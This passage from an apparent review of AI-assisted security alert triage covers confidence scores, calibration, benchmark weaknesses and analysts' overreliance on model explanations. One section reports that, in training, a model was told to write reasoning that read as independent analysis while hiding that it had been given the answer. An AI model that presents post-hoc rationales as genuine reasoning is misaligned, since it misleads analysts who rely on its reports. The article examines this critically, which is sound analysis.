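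The debate between the roles can't explain why AIDA missed so few attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to close a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed escalating. It never escalated an attack alert that the Strategist had proposed closing, and with GPT-4.1 it never triggered another round. The Strategist had therefore already proposed escalating all 218 attack alerts before the Adversary saw them.

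A smaller experiment on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, had results in the same direction. The table shows its reported rates converted to numbers of alerts.

| Roles used | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

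The full system missed as many attack alerts as the Strategist alone. It raised four fewer false alarms but processed more than five times as much text. The differences in errors are small, and Tsegai and colleagues found a statistically clear benefit only from adding the Judge when the system already had an Adversary. For a SOC mainly worried about false dismissals, these results don't justify adding the Adversary.

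Research on other tasks also gives limited support for using a separate reviewer. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in programs, documents and scripts, then asked a model to find them. Review in a fresh session did better than a repeated review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single one. Every method found less than 30% of the errors.

The Strategist's instructions may explain much of AIDA's advantage. They tell it to try other search terms when a search finds little, and not to treat a lack of related events as evidence that a scanning alert is harmless, since the alert's own contents may be the only sign of an attack. This advice is good and suits this test particularly well.

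### Most of the attack alerts were web scanning

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from website scanning, either guessing page addresses or looking for weaknesses in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Two detection rules for web server errors raised all 220, and neither raised a harmless alert in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, doing better than AIDA on both counts. The filter would be useless in a SOC where ordinary visitors also cause these errors. But because it would do so well here, a high score on this test is weak evidence of skilled investigation.

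Of the other five attack alerts, three came from a scan for network services and two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. AIDA caught one of the five. A SOC has more reason to worry about a stolen administrator account than about scanning, which happens to public websites all the time.

The study also counts alerts rather than attacks. Direct-Prompt closed 91 attack alerts, but it escalated 86 alerts from the page-address guessing and 47 from the WordPress scan, so an analyst would still have learned of both attacks. A false dismissal does more harm when an attack produces only one alert.

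In another simulated company, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 337 alerts. The attack included password cracking and data theft, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 20 alerts came from each. AIDA's performance depended heavily on the model. On the 300-alert sample, the small model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's totals, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts.

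### Predefined queries in a Norwegian study

AIDA has to choose between closing and escalating an alert even when the evidence meets neither standard. The agent in ManageEngine's *Using Investigation Agent*, by contrast, may pause when it finds no relevant alerts or lacks the logs for a query, and ask the analyst whether to extend the period, try other data or continue. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, allows a verdict of "uncertain".

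The Norwegian researchers tested how much prepared searches improve a model's verdict. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of logs from a web server. One set of logs covered a password-guessing attack, and the other covered a quiet period. In the simpler version of the test, a model received the alert and a summary of the network alerts, then gave a verdict.

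In the full version, the model chose up to four searches from a prepared list, such as the most common alerts or the addresses that caused them. It could add one query of its own, and it always had to supply keywords for a search of the text logs. Software limited the time range and number of results for each query and blocked any query that could change data. The model then summarised the results in one step and gave a verdict in another. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model on each set of logs. The table gives the percentage of runs before and after the searches were added.

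| Model | Attack judged malicious | Attack judged benign | Quiet period judged benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 → 94 | 1 → 0 | 14 → 89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 → 95 | 35 → 3 | 63 → 85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 → 81 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 52 |

Without the searches, no model ever recognised the attack. The paper's text describes these verdicts as "benign", but its table shows that about two thirds were "uncertain", a reasonable answer to a vague alert and a short summary. Only Gemma judged everything benign. With the searches, the models recognised the attack in 93% of runs on average, and wrong "benign" verdicts fell from 34% to 2%.

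The results for the quiet period were weaker. GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time, so it would have sent every false alarm to an analyst. Gemma's correct verdicts fell by almost half. Finding 286 failed logins is good evidence of an attack, but finding nothing unusual in half an hour of logs is weaker evidence that no attack took place.

The 100 runs all used the same alert, so they show how consistent each model was but not how well it would do on different alerts. The searches gave the models evidence that the summary lacked, including the failed logins. The study doesn't compare prepared searches with searches the model writes entirely by itself, so the improvement may come from having more evidence rather than from the prepared list.

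Prepared searches do have an advantage when they find nothing, because a SOC can run the same query on many simulated attacks and measure how often it finds traces. That rate is the 60% in the Bayes calculation. A query that a model wrote for a single alert has not been tested this way. If the SOC always searched for remote logins to a server in the hour before an alert, it would know how much an empty result should count towards closing FIN-BK-02.

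## What a confidence score means

The 0.92 confidence score on FIN-BK-02 should reflect all the evidence in the case, including searches that found nothing. Whether about 92 of every 100 verdicts with this score are correct depends on how the system produced the score, which vendors rarely explain.

### Four numbers with the same name

Products and papers use "confidence" for at least four different numbers.

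| Kind | Where the number comes from | What 0.92 would mean for FIN-BK-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a number in its answer | The model generated the text "0.92" |
| Token probability | Software reads how probable the model made the word for its verdict | "Benign" had a 92% chance of coming next |
| Agreement | Software repeats the investigation and counts the verdicts | 23 of 25 runs closed the alert |
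| Trained judge | A second model, trained on past verdicts marked right or wrong, scores the new one | The judge gave "correct" a probability of 92% |

None of these scores is automatically the chance that the verdict is right. Agreement, for example, measures how often repeated runs reach the same verdict. In the invented test of the FIN-BK-02 rationale, the model closed the unaltered alert in 19 of 20 runs, largely because of the account's name. The agreement of 0.95 would be just as high if an intruder were using the account. The number of runs also limits which scores are possible. When Tsegai and colleagues take the majority of three investigations, agreement can only be two thirds or 1.

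Google describes its agent's score as a measure of certainty "based on the available corroborating evidence", but doesn't explain how the agent calculates it. AgileBlue's *Sapphire AI Decisioning & Confidence Scoring* describes a scale from 0 to 100. If a case gets a benign verdict with a score of 80 or more, the software closes it after 10 minutes, unless new alerts change the assessment. Read as a probability, a score of 80 means a one in five chance that the verdict is wrong. AgileBlue gives no error rate for these closures, so a customer can't tell whether the real chance is higher or lower.

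### Calibration and the Brier score

A score is calibrated if the share of correct verdicts at each value matches that value. Suppose a model gives ten verdicts a confidence of 0.9 and seven of them are right. The model looks overconfident by 20 percentage points, but with only ten verdicts, a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

The Brier score measures the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

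Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Each of the seven correct verdicts contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25. A lower score is better. A model that wrote 0.5 every time would also score 0.25. The two Gemini models in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* scored 0.25 and 0.18 on their stated confidence.

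The Brier score combines two properties that a SOC should look at separately:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r)

Here r is the overall share of correct verdicts. The calibration error is calculated by grouping the verdicts by score, squaring the gap between the score and the share correct in each group, and averaging over all verdicts. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share correct and r. It is high when the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The table compares three ways of scoring the same ten verdicts, for which r(1 − r) is 0.21.

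| Scores for the ten verdicts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 for five, all right; 0.5 for five, two of them right | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.145 |

The scores in the second row are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to close, because any threshold accepts all ten verdicts or none. The scores in the third row are miscalibrated, yet a SOC could close the five alerts scored 0.8 without a mistake. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than a lack of separation between scores. If verdicts scored 0.8 are right almost every time, software can relabel 0.8 as 0.99, but relabelling can't separate verdicts with the same score.

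Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found the same pattern when they compared several kinds of score. A small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about a passage of text, and got 81% right. They then measured how many answers they could accept without review using each score if 95% of the accepted answers had to be correct.

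| Source of the score | Calibration error | Resolution | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0% |
| Same model asked to judge the answer | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.029 | 0.051 | 15.4% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.07 | 0.064 | 62.1% |

The model's stated confidence was the best-calibrated score but the least useful, because it took only eight different values and stayed close to the model's average accuracy. The trained classifier's score was the most useful despite having the worst calibration error, which rescaling almost eliminated. A larger model would probably describe its own uncertainty better than this one, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current triage products. The results are still a good reason to ask a vendor about a score's resolution (how well it separates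 correct verdicts from incorrect ones) as well as its calibration.

Stated confidence can also be badly calibrated. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) compares models' confidence that code is secure with how often the code is secure. The average gap was about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and up to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. Training can make the score uninformative, as with the tuned models in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, which output 0.9 for every answer.

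### Why reasoning makes the verdict token almost certain

If a model outputs only a label, the probability of that label can be a useful score. But if the model reasons first, the trace usually ends with a conclusion, such as "this activity is benign". The label "benign" then has a probability close to 1, whether or not the conclusion is right.

The overall probability of a benign verdict is an average over all the traces the model might write:

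P(benign | alert) = Σ P(trace | alert) × P(benign | alert, trace)

Suppose 70% of the possible traces for an alert conclude that it is benign and 30% conclude that it is malicious, and the model gives the verdict at the end of each trace a probability of 0.999. The overall probability of "benign" is about 0.70, but a SOC that runs the model once sees 0.999 whichever trace it gets. The uncertainty is in which trace the model writes, so repeated runs would show it but the probability of a single verdict doesn't.

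In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They removed every mention of the final answer from the reasoning trace, kept the answer itself fixed, and recalculated its probability. They then measured how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Removing the answer from the trace raised it to 0.48, while removing the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Most of the drop therefore came from the trace already containing the answer.

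Agreement across ten runs often held up much better when the model reasoned. Its ranking score rose from 0.35 to 0.68 on mathematical questions but fell from 0.53 to 0.26 on pictures of pets, so the researchers' description of agreement as robust is too general. Measuring agreement also requires repeated runs, and each run of a triage agent may be a whole investigation.

A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models were generally overconfident and became more so with deeper reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after it reasons, which improved calibration on mathematics and general questions. In triage, an analyst could compare the two numbers to see how much the model's confidence changed as it reasoned.

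### How CrowdStrike trained a model and its judge

In work published in July 2026, Khanna and colleagues ran into the token problem when they trained CrowdStrike's triage model to reason. Their data came from Windows machines, and analysts at a large SOC had labelled each detection malicious or benign. They trained the model on 388,336 detections from eight weeks, validated it on 59,162 from the next two weeks, and tested it on 42,686 from the following week. This order resembles real use, where a SOC sets a threshold on past alerts and applies it to new ones.

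Each detection lists the command, the processes that led to it, and how common the file is. Some also include notes from threat hunters and the percentage of detections that people had confirmed as threats, so part of the model's accuracy may come from earlier human judgements, which another SOC might not have.

In the first of four training stages, software searched for a better prompt. A handwritten prompt was 62.0% accurate on the validation data. Optimising for accuracy alone raised this to 87.5%, but the resulting prompt consisted of rigid rules, such as calling a detection benign whenever the file's prevalence was 70 or more. The researchers considered such rules brittle and unhelpful to analysts, so they had another model grade each prompt on five qualities, including whether it encouraged reasoning across several fields. They then scored each prompt by multiplying its accuracy by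 its lowest grade. The prompt with the highest score was 72.0% accurate.

The readable prompt therefore did 15.5 percentage points worse than the rigid rules at this stage. The rules might have failed on later data, as the researchers feared, but they don't report how the rules did in the test week. A rigid rule is also useful as an explanation, because anyone who knows the rule knows what decided the verdict. The readable prompt tells the model that no single field should decide the outcome, so a rationale that weighs five fields evenly may do so because of that instruction.

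The second stage trained the model on its own successful reasoning. The model wrote reasoning traces for the training detections, and the researchers kept those that reached the analysts' label. For detections the model got wrong, they gave a model the label and asked for an argument that led to it. In early attempts, the model mentioned that it had been given the answer. The researchers then told it to write as if it were working out the answer from the evidence. A second model rated how much each text read like independent analysis, and texts that scored at least 3 out of 5 went into the training data. If an analyst had mislabelled a detection, this step could produce a persuasive argument for the mistake.

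The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the right format and 0 otherwise. The share of detections it got right on every attempt rose from about half to three quarters, and its average response shrank from 426 tokens to under 300. The reward didn't depend on whether the statements in the trace were true.

The fourth stage produced the confidence score. The researchers trained a separate copy of the original model as a judge. It reads the detection, the trace and the verdict, and outputs one word, "correct" or "incorrect". It doesn't write out any reasoning first, so the probability of that word still carries information:

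p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the log-probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect". For training, the researchers had the triage model attempt each detection four times and marked each verdict against the analysts' label. The judge needed this training. An untrained version gave almost every verdict a score near 0.73, so no threshold could pick out a reliable group.

The researchers set the threshold for closing alerts at the lowest score above which at least 98% of the benign verdicts in the validation data were right, because analysts had told them they were comfortable with automatic closing at that level. A score above the threshold puts a verdict in a group that was 98% right during two particular weeks. A score of 0.99, like the one for the PowerPoint detection, doesn't necessarily mean a 99% chance of being right. Khanna and colleagues report no Brier score for the judge,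 and they trained it on an artificially balanced mix of examples, which can shift its scores away from real frequencies.

### What happened in the test week

Precision is the share of closed detections that were benign. Recall is the share of all benign detections that the system closed. The table compares the full system with a model that Khanna and colleagues trained to output only a label, where the label's token probability is the score. Both used thresholds from the validation weeks.

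| System and setting | Validation precision | Validation recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, high confidence | 98.9% | 7.2% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Reasoning and judge, high confidence | 98.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Label only, medium confidence | 95.7% | 85.1% | 89.2% | 75.6% |
| Reasoning and judge, medium confidence | 95.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 74.0% |

The main result is that recall rose from 21.8% to 64.8% at the high-confidence setting. CrowdStrike presents this as a gain at the same 98% precision and leaves out that precision fell to 90.8%. For every 1,000 benign detections in the test week, the label-only model would close 218 along with about 4 malicious ones, while the reasoning system would close 648 along with about 66 malicious ones.

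At its medium setting, the label-only model closed 75.6% of the benign detections with a precision of 89.2%, so it did about as well as the reasoning system at roughly 90% precision. Khanna and colleagues don't report what the reasoning system could close in the test week at 98% precision, so its advantage for automatic closing is unproven. Its advantage on malicious verdicts is much clearer, with a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 53.0%, compared with 98.3% and 34.7% for the label-only model.

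Like the judge, the triage model got worse, with accuracy falling from 87.7% on a validation sample to 82.6% in the test week. Versions of the system from earlier training stages, each with its own judge, also missed the 98% target, with test precision between 88.7% and 92.1%.

With this drift, analysts who had accepted one wrong automatic closure in 50 would have got one in 11, and they could not have detected the change from the scores. A SOC that closed 10,000 alerts would have closed 920 of them wrongly instead of the 200 it expected.

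Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts would reveal low precision. If analysts rechecked 100 closures a week and suspended automatic closing when they found six or more mistakes, they would catch a week like the test week about 91% of the time. They would suspend closing needlessly in less than 2% of weeks when precision was 98%. Khanna and colleagues estimate an hour per detection, so this would take 100 hours of work a week, which a large SOC could justify but a small one might not.

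Precision also depends on how common attacks are. The published results for a sample of 1,000 test detections imply that about 61% were malicious. If the whole test week had this mix, the reasoning system closed about 4% of the malicious detections. If only 10% of detections were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be above 99%, but it would still close about 4% of the malicious ones. A SOC should therefore ask for the share of malicious alerts closed as well as the precision.

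Statistical guarantees don't remove the problem of drift. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) derives a limit on the rate of wrong automatic decisions, but the limit holds only if old and new alerts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A change between weeks breaks this condition. Small samples cause a separate problem. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested detectors for machine sounds and AI-generated images. Thresholds chosen to just meet the permitted error rate on 200 examples exceeded it in 49% to 73% of simulated trials. Stricter statistical bounds prevented this when the data were exchangeable. Khanna and colleagues had enough data to make chance a minor concern, but a SOC with 200 labelled alerts would face both drift and sampling error.

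The study also tested general-purpose models without this training. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, was 66.6% accurate and called 53% of the malicious detections benign. None of these models had learned from the SOC's own labels, and newer models may do better. CrowdStrike advertises an accuracy of over 98% for its product, but that figure comes from a different test and isn't comparable to any of the study's results.

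### Deriving the threshold from costs

Analysts chose the 98% target because it felt comfortable. A SOC can instead derive a threshold from what mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that an alert is an attack, M the cost of missing an attack, and R the cost of a needless review. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × M, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Closing is cheaper when

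p × M < (1 − p) × R, or p < R / (R + M)

If a missed attack costs 10 times as much as a needless review, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

| Cost of a missed attack, in needless reviews | Close only if the chance of attack is below | Confidence needed in a benign verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.909 |
| 49 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.9999 |

The table can also be read in reverse, to find what closing a case implies about the harm of a missed attack. If AgileBlue's scores are literal probabilities, closing a case at 80 makes sense only if a missed attack is at most four times as bad as a needless review. Closing FIN-BK-02 at 0.92 makes sense only if it is at most 11.5 times as bad. Most organisations would probably consider a missed intruder on a finance server worse than that.

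The formula applies to each alert, whereas a precision target applies to the average. Suppose software closes 1,000 alerts and 20 are attacks, so its precision is 98%. Suppose also that the 900 alerts with the highest scores include 9 of the attacks and the other 100 include 11. Each alert in the second group then has an 11% chance of being an attack, so a SOC with a cost ratio of 10 should escalate all of them, despite the 98% overall precision. A SOC that uses a target like Khanna's should also check the error rate just above the threshold.

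The right threshold varies between machines because a missed attack does more harm on some than on others. For a server where a missed attack would do as much harm as 10,000 needless reviews, the SOC would need a confidence of at least 0.9999 to close an alert. To establish that such a score is accurate, analysts would have to recheck about 30,000 closures without finding a mistake. A score alone therefore can't realistically justify closing an alert on such a machine, and a decisive check, such as looking up the file's hash, is more useful.

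### A simulation without analysts

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that a SOC should build these costs into what analysts see. Their proposed display shows a calibrated probability of attack, an uncertainty label, and a recommendation based on the cost formula. They tested it on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled network traffic, with two standard statistical classifiers and a cost ratio of 10. They used fixed rules in place of analysts, escalating alerts at a probability of 0.5 for an ordinary display, 0.7 for a misleading display, and the calculated threshold of 0.0909 for the proposed display.

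| Classifier and display | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, misleading | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, ordinary | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, misleading | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

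The results show how much a threshold matters when missed attacks are costly. They aren't evidence about how people respond to the displays, because nobody was shown one. The researchers assumed that analysts who see raw confidence would wait for a score of 0.7, and the extra missed attacks follow largely from that assumption. Even so, with the random forest, the misleading display led to slightly lower costs than the ordinary one.

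The proposed display also has a safety rule that escalates any alert with high uncertainty, which the researchers define as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. The rule never changes a decision, because those probabilities are already far above the escalation threshold of 0.0909. The paper also doesn't compare the display with escalating everything, which would miss no attacks and incur a penalty of 1 for each harmless record. The display with logistic regression beats that policy only if the test contained more than 43,256 harmless records.

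Chowdhury and Tanvir also planned, but did not run, a study in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would triage the same alerts with all three displays. The paper reports no results from the study and defers it to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval. Some sentences in the same section use the past tense, as if recruitment had already happened.

### Whether analysts should see the number

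The best argument for showing a score is that it can help analysts decide which escalated alerts to open first. Khanna's results support this use, since the precision of high-confidence malicious verdicts barely changed in the test week. Misordering the queue also does less harm than wrongly closing an alert, because someone can still read an alert that remains in the queue.

A confidence score is easy to misread without its verdict. A score of 0.92 means an 8% chance of attack if the verdict is benign and a 92% chance if it is malicious. In Khanna's system, the reported score is the judge's certainty in its own answer, so the judge can call a verdict "incorrect" with a score of 0.99. An analyst who saw only the score would think the judge had endorsed the verdict.

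Some scores are also less precise than their two decimal places imply. Khanna's scores clustered at both ends of the scale, and for several groups of verdicts the medium and low settings accepted the same detections. A label of "high" or "not high" would have preserved most of the information. Microsoft describes no score for its agent. Omitting a score avoids false precision but gives a SOC no way to hold back the agent's less certain closures.

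Software that closes alerts needs the confidence score, and the SOC should store the score with the verdict and the method that produced it. A measured error rate would probably help analysts more. For FIN-BK-02, the display could replace 0.92 with a line saying that analysts rechecked 200 similar closures in the past month and found 9 mistakes. An analyst can weigh 9 in 200 against the consequences of losing a finance server, and can tell from the date whether the check is still current.

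## What explanations do to analysts' judgement

An analyst who opens a verdict like the one on FIN-BK-02 can accept it immediately or first spend a few minutes checking the records behind it. Overreliance means accepting a wrong verdict when a check would have exposed the error. Underreliance means rejecting a correct verdict. For a benign verdict, overreliance leads to a false dismissal and underreliance to a needless investigation.

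### When a check is worth the time

Suppose a check takes C minutes and an error that slips through costs L minutes of later work. If the analyst believes that the verdict has a chance p of being wrong, a check saves p × L minutes on average. It is worth doing when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If accepting a wrong verdict loses 100 minutes and checking a verdict takes 4, checking saves time on average when more than 4% of verdicts are wrong. An analyst who thinks 6% of such verdicts are wrong will check. A fluent rationale might lower that estimate to 2% without adding any evidence, and the analyst then stops checking. But if the rationale links each statement to its record and cuts the check to one minute, the threshold falls to 1%, and checking is worthwhile again at the analyst's 2% estimate.

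The table shows what happens if 6% of the verdicts really are wrong.

| What the analyst sees | Believed chance of error | Time to check | Checking pays above | Does the analyst check? | Average cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 6% | 4 min | 4% | Yes | 4 min |
| Verdict and fluent rationale | 2% | 4 min | 4% | No | 6 min |
| Verdict, fluent rationale and record links | 2% | 1 min | 1% | Yes | 1 min |

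A rationale can also give an analyst good reason to think a verdict is less likely to be wrong. If only 2% of the verdicts are wrong, skipping the check loses 2 minutes on average, while doing it takes 4, so skipping is the better choice. The analyst will still accept a wrong verdict now and then, so a SOC needs to know how often the verdicts are wrong to tell whether its analysts check too little.

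The calculation assumes that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only a share d of errors, checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > C. If an intruder has altered the backup script on FIN-BK-02, d is close to zero for links to E1, E2 and E3, because all three records are genuine. Links help only if some of them lead to evidence that could contradict the verdict, such as the script's hash.

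An intruder on a finance server would cause a far greater loss than 100 minutes, so an analyst who bore the full loss would check almost everything.

### When an explanation replaces the evidence

In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), people caught far fewer errors with a model's explanation than with the source text. The 162 participants, recruited online, each reviewed 15 answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible but incorrect ones that the researchers had told a model to write. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that search software ranked closest to the answer, and the third saw only a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

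| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them and the 30% error rate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because readers of the explanations missed more errors than readers of the paragraphs but accepted nearly every correct answer. Readers of the paragraphs rejected some correct answers.

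Errors are probably rarer in triage, which would make the explanations look even better. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have judged 95% correctly and the paragraph group 84%. But the explanation group would still have missed three times as large a share of the errors, so a SOC that compared displays by overall accuracy would choose the one that lets more attacks through.

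The participants gave no sign of noticing the problem. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements and about equally trusting of their supporting material. But the explanation group trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. Asking analysts whether they trust a rationale may therefore not reveal that it makes them less critical of the verdict.

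Some features of the study design made overreliance likely. The explanation group could not open the article, so they could not check the source. The instructions also told them that a different AI would check each answer, which gave them a reason to treat the text as a second opinion. In fact, the prompt instructed the model to justify the answer, though its output sometimes contradicted a wrong one. A triage system that asks a model for a rationale supporting a finished verdict is set up in much the same way.

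The harm was mainly in answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to the animal. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups for single facts, such as a location. A triage verdict is more like the list of threats, since it depends on several records and how they fit together.

### When the evidence is next to the explanation

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave every participant access to the evidence and varied only the explanation. Each of the 208 online participants considered eight claims that a language model had judged true or false, half of them incorrectly. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then use the model's verdict or ask for more research.

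| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Correct verdicts accepted | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Explanations clearly reduced how much evidence people opened, but they had no significant effect on which verdicts people accepted. The explanations quoted the relevant parts of the documents, so people may have found what they needed with fewer clicks. The study could have missed an effect on acceptance because each group made only about 280 decisions on wrong verdicts. The results are compatible with explanations of the verdict raising overreliance by 10 percentage points or more.

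Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the model's output successfully. Their experiment can't establish this, because every group had the evidence, and participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Their results on trust are also hard to interpret. They report that people with more trust in the system accepted more of its verdicts overall, but fewer within each of the three groups. Both can be true only if the groups differ substantially, and the paper reports no such difference.

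The study provides better evidence that people look at sources when doing so is easy. About two thirds of participants opened every document. In earlier experiments cited in the study, only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to evidence on external websites. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but the gap is in the direction the checking-cost model predicts.

Time pressure also matters. In a pilot without a time limit, people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the model. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim, partly to make participants pay attention to the model. Analysts in a busy SOC work under similar pressure.

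An explanation therefore seems most dangerous when it is all the reader has. Both experiments used members of the public, who had little to lose from a mistake, and showed them far more errors than a useful triage system would make. Analysts know more about their subject, but they see long runs of correct verdicts, which give them less reason to check the next one.

### What security staff report

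In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept output from a less accurate system if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One interviewee thought that additional information that was 60% accurate would still save time, since analysts would learn from experience to tell when it was wrong.

This attitude is reasonable if the evidence lets analysts catch errors quickly. But analysts can't learn from a false dismissal that nobody discovers, and an explanation can look well supported when it isn't. The researchers present one such explanation as a good example. It summarises three log entries: a failed login to the account "admin", a successful switch from that account to the administrator account "root" 51 seconds later, and an outgoing connection a minute after that. The explanation clearly describes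 a brute-force attack that gained access. This might be what happened, but the entries don't establish it, because they show just one failed attempt and no successful remote login. The explanation also assigns an ATT&CK label for the Windows command shell, although the programs in the log belong to Linux and similar systems.

The survey and interviews recorded what people said they would accept, but did not test whether a convincing explanation led anyone to accept a wrong verdict.

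Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, observed two focus groups of master's students making security decisions. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. The group with models did better on most tasks. The largest gap was on a legitimate email, which 88% of that group and 18% of the unaided group recognised as harmless. However, several students with a model chose the wrong defence on one of the hardest questions.

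The paper warns of overreliance, but the researchers did not deliberately give students wrong advice, so a student who chose the wrong defence may have followed a bad suggestion or made an independent mistake. The researchers also conclude that models help most when their users are resilient, as measured by a questionnaire on recovering from stress. Resilience scores correlated with accuracy at 0.86 in the group with models and 0.49 in the group without them. With groups this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

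The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, published in August 2026, considered overreliance a greater risk than hallucination. The interviewers gave them a list of five risks to rate, so the ranking reflects opinions about a prepared list. Participants rated overreliance highly mainly because it could let a real attack through. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

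They blamed people more than technology, and their seven explanations fit the terms of the checking-cost model.

| Change in the calculation | Causes that practitioners described |
|---|---|
| The believed chance of error falls | Lack of expertise, growing trust, and coherent explanations of wrong answers |
| Checking feels more expensive | Time pressure, burnout and fatigue |
| The loss feels smaller | Less personal accountability when an AI shares the decision |
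| Checks find fewer errors | Constant use, which weakens the ability to check independently |

One SOC manager described how skipping reviews becomes a habit. People skip one because the model has been working well, nothing happens, and they skip the next. This can go on for a long time even if some verdicts are wrong. At a 2% error rate, there is a 55% chance that 30 unchecked verdicts are all correct.

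Participants disagreed about whether explanations would help. Many wanted reasons and sources so that they could verify a verdict. Others replied that the sources may be unreliable and that a model can give sound-looking reasons for a wrong answer. Both groups may be right, because checking a verdict takes less effort when its source is easy to open, but a persuasive reason makes checking seem less necessary.

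Most of the practitioners wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would reduce false dismissals by the model but could encourage analysts to dismiss its warnings. The same manager said a model had kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern. An analyst who has cleared 50 such alerts will probably expect FIN-BK-02 to be another backup, whatever the model's verdict.

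### An assistant in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) records what analysts did with a model's output on real alerts. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC during a 14-month study and built an assistant called the Companion. It searches logs, looks up addresses and identifies machine owners, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst can use, change or ignore the draft, and makes the final decision. Six other analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets (the SOC's case records) between late April and the end of July 2026.

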